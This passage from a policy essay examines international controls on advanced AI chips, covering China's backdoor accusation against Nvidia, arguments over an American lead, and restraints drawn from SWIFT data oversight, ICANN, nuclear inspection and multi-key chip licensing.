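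Beijing raised this fear before any such chip existed. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

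Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that they had no kill switches either, and should not have them. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government built-in access and that researchers soon found to be flawed. Reber distinguished hidden hardware controls from optional software that the chip's owner controls. Fleet Intelligence is software, but Nvidia no longer lets these cloud companies choose whether to use it.

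The summons is weak evidence of what Chinese officials feared, because they also wanted companies to buy domestic chips and the accusation gave companies a reason to do so. But it shows that a proposal in Congress was enough to damage confidence in a chip that lacked the feature.

Some American critics share the concern. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that on-chip controls would be a government-mandated security weakness and, at worst, a way to watch all computing on the chips. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), hackers would have reason to attack any body that could disable chips, even if that body never misused the power itself.

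Supporters have tried to design controls that are harder to turn to other uses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a chip that could run on a licence from any one of several major states, so it would stop only if all of them refused. This would make coercion by one government much harder, but it would also let any of those states protect a dangerous project by licensing its chips.

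### Is a national lead a form of safety?

Some advocates of chip controls would reject much of the distinction between safety and strategy. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting the millions of chips he expected the most capable models to need. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), also by Amodei, argues that the resulting lead would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. A developer that pauses for six months of safety testing stays ahead of a rival two years behind, but not of one a month behind. On this view, a licence that officials use to slow China still serves safety.

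The argument depends on whether the leaders would spend their time on safety, which export controls don't require. An American company that is two years ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company, so it has little reason to slow down unless a law or an agreement makes both do so. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, which gives Amodei a commercial interest in the controls, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

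Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also want the United States to stay competitive, but they see danger in too large a lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they predict that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain sole control of AI far more capable than humans. They propose that governments track AI chips as carefully as nuclear material, and they suggest chips that stop working in unauthorised places. The tracking is meant to keep chips from terrorists, a goal they expect China to share. Using it against China would undermine that part of the plan, which depends on China believing that the controls are aimed at terrorists.

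Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the race itself is largely a story that Americans tell. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese drive to reach superintelligence first, and that talk of a race encourages companies to take risks and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on the dangers they share. The US-China talks planned for September 2026 give him some support. Before the talks, *The New York Times* reported that an American subsidiary of Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker, had shipped more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies used them. According to Pao, this dispute over chip access added uncertainty to the talks. But after almost four years of broad controls, the two governments were still preparing to discuss AI safety, so the controls had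 not ended cooperation.

The British research institute Chatham House doubts that chips are worth much as a bargaining tool. Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to smuggling, to algorithms that do more with less hardware, and to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released strong models despite the controls. DeepSeek is an ambiguous example, because its founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The paper also says that repeated changes in American policy make planning difficult for allies. Chatham House would add compute thresholds, limits on what users can ask powerful models to do, and identity checks at cloud companies. Together these would be harder to evade, but a government could also use each for other purposes.

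A supporter of a safety licence could concede that officials would sometimes misuse it and still think it worth having. Suppose the licence covers 90 percent of the world's advanced compute and detects 80 percent of the dangerous training runs it covers. If dangerous runs are spread evenly, it catches 72 out of 100. If officials use it to hold back rivals, enough countries may switch to other chips to reduce its coverage to 50 percent, and it would then catch 40. If officials instead trade away the tests for a third of the operators it covers, it catches 48. Both results are much better than catching none.

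In this invented example, the two kinds of drift harm safety in different ways. Strategic use denies chips to some safe operators but can leave the tests intact for the rest, so most of the harm to safety comes later, as countries leave. Bargaining use lets untested operators through at once. The example assumes that dangerous runs are spread evenly across countries. If the countries that left were the ones most likely to allow reckless training, the licence would catch fewer than 40, and a narrower licence that they accepted might have caught more.

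## What could hold a control to its purpose

A safety licence on chips covers only buyers who stay with American chips, so the government that runs it has a selfish reason to limit its own power over them.

### Why a powerful state might bind itself

Clayton and colleagues derive this result for payment systems. In the earlier example, foreign banks earn 100 with a powerful country's service and 60 if their governments ban it. The governments ban the service if the country would take 50 of the 100, but keep it if the country is bound to take only 20. Any binding promise to take less than 40 leaves the banks better off than a ban would.

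In the model, the powerful country promises to take a fixed share of what the banks earn, so it gains when they earn more. If it instead took the difference between their earnings with and without its service, it would gain by making their alternatives worse. If the promised share is small enough, banks use the network exactly as much as they would if nobody could coerce them, and their countries lose only the payment.

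Writing for the International Monetary Fund, Clayton and colleagues treat the fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization (WTO) as promises of this kind by the United States. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) takes a similar view and cites the political scientist Stephen Krasner's point that a dominant power can make everyone better off while choosing the arrangement that suits it best.

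The weak point is that the model assumes the powerful country keeps its promise. Once banks depend on the service, it could break the promise and take 50. Suppose it values a payment next year at a fraction d of the same payment now, and that users need T years to leave after a broken promise. Keeping the promise forever is worth 20/(1 − d). Breaking it brings 50 a year for T years and then nothing. Keeping it pays only if

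d^T ≥ 0.6.

If users can leave within a year, d has to be at least 0.6, which most governments would meet. It has to be at least 0.90 if leaving takes five years, and 0.95 if it takes ten. The lock-in that makes a hub powerful therefore makes a promise of restraint harder to believe. A president with four years in office may care little about what happens after that.

A government can also disable an institution it helped create. The United States co-founded the WTO, whose Appellate Body gave final rulings on trade disputes, but later blocked new appointments to that body. It has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

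### Outside review of SWIFT data

The EU could bargain over SWIFT's European records once the Treasury could no longer reach them with a subpoena. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a revised one in July.

The agreement, whose text is in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2010), allows the Treasury to use the data only against terrorism and its financing. It has several layers of checks:

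- The Treasury sends its request to SWIFT and a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. It has to show why it needs the data, ask for as little as possible and leave out payments made through the EU's common system for euro transfers.
- SWIFT hands over the data only after Europol has confirmed that the request meets these conditions.
- The Treasury has to delete what it has not used within five years, and it may not mine the data for patterns.
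- Before each search, an analyst has to record a reason to link the person to terrorism. Independent overseers, including one whom the European Commission appoints, can watch searches as they happen and block them.

Either side can suspend the agreement immediately if the other breaches it. After the first five years, it renews one year at a time unless one side gives notice.

The overseers have used their powers. Treasury analysts made 29,807 searches in the three years to November 2021, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). The overseers checked all of them, questioned 697 and blocked 114, about one in 260, because the search terms were too broad. The review team found no breaches in 20 searches chosen at random. The checks were also quick, since Europol took two days on average to verify a request and the overseers reviewed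 every search within one working day. The Commission is not a neutral judge, because Europol received almost half of the leads from the searches. But that benefit also gives both sides a reason to keep the arrangement working.

Europol's check is weaker than the overseers'. In the first six months the Treasury sent four nearly identical requests, which Europol's supervisory body found too abstract to verify. The same body later said, in a statement reproduced in Statewatch's *EU-USA*, that Europol neither sees the data nor knows how much SWIFT transfers. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS 2019) thought Europol handled the requests well overall, but found that it relied on the Treasury's word about an annual analysis justifying the Treasury's choice of countries and message types. No one confirmed that Europol and SWIFT had received the same request.

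The agreement did not settle whether the National Security Agency had access to SWIFT by other means, as had been reported. In October 2013 the European Parliament's *Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement* (2013) passed 280 to 254, but Parliament could only ask the Commission to suspend the agreement. Two weeks earlier the Commission had declined to do so because it had no evidence of illegal access, according to Agence Europe's *Commission will not call for TFTP suspension* (2013). Members of the Parliament complained that no EU government had opened an investigation that could establish the facts. The agreement's overseers could not establish them either, because they see only the Treasury's searches.

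### Handing over the internet's root

The United States gave up its power over the internet's root zone altogether. The root zone is the master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .ru, and computers use it to find where to look up the addresses under each one. ICANN, a California nonprofit, managed the list under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve every change. In 2005, after thousands of complaints, the department asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a new domain for pornography. ICANN rejected the domain and didn't approve it until 2011.

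Other governments had long objected to this arrangement, and the Snowden disclosures added to the pressure. In March 2014 the department said it would let the contract lapse, provided no government or intergovernmental body took its place. The contract ended on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge refused four states' request to stop the handover. Companies, technical groups, users and governments can now act together to remove ICANN's board.

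Ukraine tested the new arrangement on 28 February 2022, when it asked ICANN to have Russia's domains revoked. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused within days, saying its policies did not let it disconnect a country on its own initiative. The US government no longer had a contract it could use to insist on the removal, but it had not asked for it. Nobody knows how ICANN, which is still subject to American law, would respond to direct American pressure.

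The handover did not cover .com addresses, because Verisign, an American company, runs that domain and must obey American courts. In June 2021 the Justice Department seized 33 web addresses used by an Iranian broadcasting organisation, including the .com address of the state channel Press TV. The channel carried on at an Iranian .ir address.

### Nuclear inspectors and reactor fuel

Nuclear supply is a closer parallel to chips, since a few countries sell physical goods that buyers could misuse. Buyers worry that their neighbours will build bombs and that suppliers will use fuel as leverage.

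The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build weapons. In 1992 its samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and the agency reported this to the United Nations Security Council the next year. The inspectors found the problem but could not stop the weapons programme, and North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002.

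Inspection can also serve the inspectors' home governments. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission that borrowed most of its staff from governments searched Iraq for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission as cover to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. That December the UN replaced the commission with a body whose inspectors were UN employees.

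India's reactors at Tarapur show why buyers worry about fuel supply. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply them for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress required buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear sites, which India refused. In 1980 the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted unanimously against a fuel shipment. President Carter, who wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, overruled the commission, and the Senate upheld his decision by two votes. In 1982 France took over the supply. The United States had set the control aside for foreign policy reasons, and India still concluded that it could not rely on American fuel.

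A reserve that no supplier controls is one answer to that fear. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large reactor. A country in good standing with the inspectors can buy from it if it loses its normal supply and can't replace it on the market. The agency's director general decides whether a country qualifies, using criteria set in advance. No country had drawn on the reserve by 2025, so it was still untested in a crisis.

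The exporters also set conditions together. Since 1992 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to recognised nuclear powers and to countries that open all their nuclear sites to inspection. In 2008 the United States, the condition's most powerful supporter, persuaded the group to exempt India, which kept its weapons. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, three of the 45 members, objected and then gave way. Supporters of the exemption point out that India agreed to put more of its civilian reactors under inspection. But the United States also wanted India as a partner and a customer. China afterwards went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, which had no exemption.

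### Courts and legislatures

American courts have recently limited what a president can do under the emergency powers law of 1977. President Trump used the law in 2025 to impose tariffs on most of the world. Five small businesses and 12 states sued, and on 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law does not authorise tariffs. It lets a president block, regulate or prohibit imports and exports, but its list of powers does not mention tariffs or duties (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Six justices held that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax.

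The administration ended the tariffs, then imposed a 10 percent tariff on all countries under the Trade Act of 1974, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. That law allows such tariffs for only 150 days unless Congress extends them. Refunds began around 11 May. By the end of July the government had paid back about $100 billion, including interest, and had accepted claims worth about $129 billion, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). An earlier estimate was that refunds could total $175 billion. Customs officials delayed the next phase of the refund system so that it would not disturb other duties (Law360's *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'*).

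This limit is real and expensive for the government. But the tariffs had been in force for about a year, and the EU and Japan had already made trade concessions under pressure from them. The refunds go to US importers, not to those governments.

The ruling does little to restrain chip controls or sanctions, because it removed the power to charge for trade but not the power to forbid it. The 25 percent charge on Nvidia's H200 chips rests on a different law. Courts also rarely review export licences, because the export control law of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the usual procedure for challenging an agency. A court ruling against a sanction may not stop it for long. An appeals court suspended the order protecting Francesca Albanese after nine days.

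Congress has less control over national emergencies than it intended. Under a 1976 law, the two chambers could end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down this kind of legislative veto in 1983, so Congress now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed the resolution. The European Parliament had more influence over US access to SWIFT's records in 2010 because the agreement granting that access could not take effect without its consent.

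### Restraints for a chip control

*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, would share control of chips among the United States and its allies. The members would regulate the most powerful AI systems at home, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and coordinate their export controls so that non-members could not undercut the rules. The name refers to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the creation of the IAEA.

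The allies have bargaining power, as the EU did when it held SWIFT's messages. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply machines, chips and memory that the United States needs. They could refuse to enforce a control unless they had a say in its use. Each is easier to pressure when it acts alone, as the Dutch government found over ASML.

Sharing a control among allies would do more to keep it from being bargained away than to keep it from being used against a rival. Japan would object if Washington traded away a safety test that Japanese companies had to pass, but it might not object if officials stretched the test to hold back China, which is also Japan's rival. Beijing would probably see little difference between controls run by such a group and the present ones. For China to trust a control, at least one inspector or decision-maker would have to come from outside the alliance.

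Other restraints could work under one government or several:

| Restraint | How it would apply to a chip licence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Officials could refuse a licence only for a listed danger, and would publish the number and grounds of refusals | The tests themselves have to stay secret |
| Outside overseers | Cleared inspectors from several countries could see the tests and block a refusal | They see only what the agency does |
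| Expiry date | The control would end unless the legislature renewed it | Officials may continue it under another law |
| Separate safety body | An agency with no duty to promote exports would decide | A president can overrule it |

Outside inspectors could check how a control is applied even if its tests are secret. The EU's overseer in Washington has a security clearance and checks searches that the public can't see. A Dutch or Brazilian inspector could check in the same way whether a Vietnamese data centre had failed the test that a Texan one passed.

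Expiry dates have worked when officials had no substitute for the expiring law. In 2015 part of the Patriot Act lapsed, including the provision that the National Security Agency had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress restored the lapsed part the next day in a form that ended the bulk collection. But when the main export control law expired in 1994, presidents declared an emergency and kept the same controls in place under the 1977 emergency powers law for most of the next 24 years. A chip control with an expiry date would need a clause that stopped officials from extending it this way.

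The Tarapur case suggests that a separate safety body could force a government to override a control in public. The United States split its Atomic Energy Commission in 1975 because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The new regulator could not stop Carter from sending the fuel, but he had to overrule it publicly, and Congress voted on his decision. An agency that answers to the commerce secretary can reverse a decision on a chip licence without anyone outside knowing.

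### What governments proposed in late 2026

In November 2026, Britain announced plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

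Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign.

These accounts describe the initiatives as efforts to make AI safe and keep it under human control. None mentions a limit on what a government may do with its power over chips. Independent checks could still help, because a chip licence would need testers trusted by more than one government.

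### The cost of sharing control

Engineers could build shared control into the chips themselves, so that chips would keep running unless several governments agreed to stop them, each using its own cryptographic key. This differs from the design already described, in which any one of several states can keep a chip running.

Suppose five governments hold keys. Each has a 20 percent chance of supporting a misuse of the control, such as shutting down a trade rival's data centre. Each has a 90 percent chance of supporting a shutdown when the danger is clear, and a 60 percent chance when experts disagree. If they decide independently, the results are:

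| Keys needed to stop the chips | Misuse goes ahead | Shutdown when danger is clear | Shutdown when danger is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government alone | 20% | 90% | 60% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 99% | 68% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 92% | 34% |
| All 5 | 0.03% | 59% | 8% |

Requiring three of the five governments to approve use of the control works better on every count than leaving the decision to one. Requiring all five makes the control almost useless when the danger is disputed, as early warnings about a new AI system probably would be. The benefit of requiring several approvals also depends on the governments deciding independently, because five allies that always followed Washington would be no better than one government deciding alone.

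Real groups that require unanimity have had the trouble the bottom row suggests. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, has 42 members, including Russia, and changes its lists of sensitive goods only by consensus. Since the invasion of Ukraine, Russia has blocked many updates, according to Western officials. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands and others have responded by adopting their own controls on new technologies, such as quantum computers.

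A control could allow for emergencies by letting any one government stop a training run for, say, 14 days. The other governments would have that time to examine the evidence, and the chips would then restart unless three governments voted to extend the halt. The rule would have to bar a second halt on the same grounds, or one government could repeatedly stop a rival's training. Fourteen days might also be too short to establish whether a model was dangerous, and the governments would then have to vote while the danger was still in dispute.
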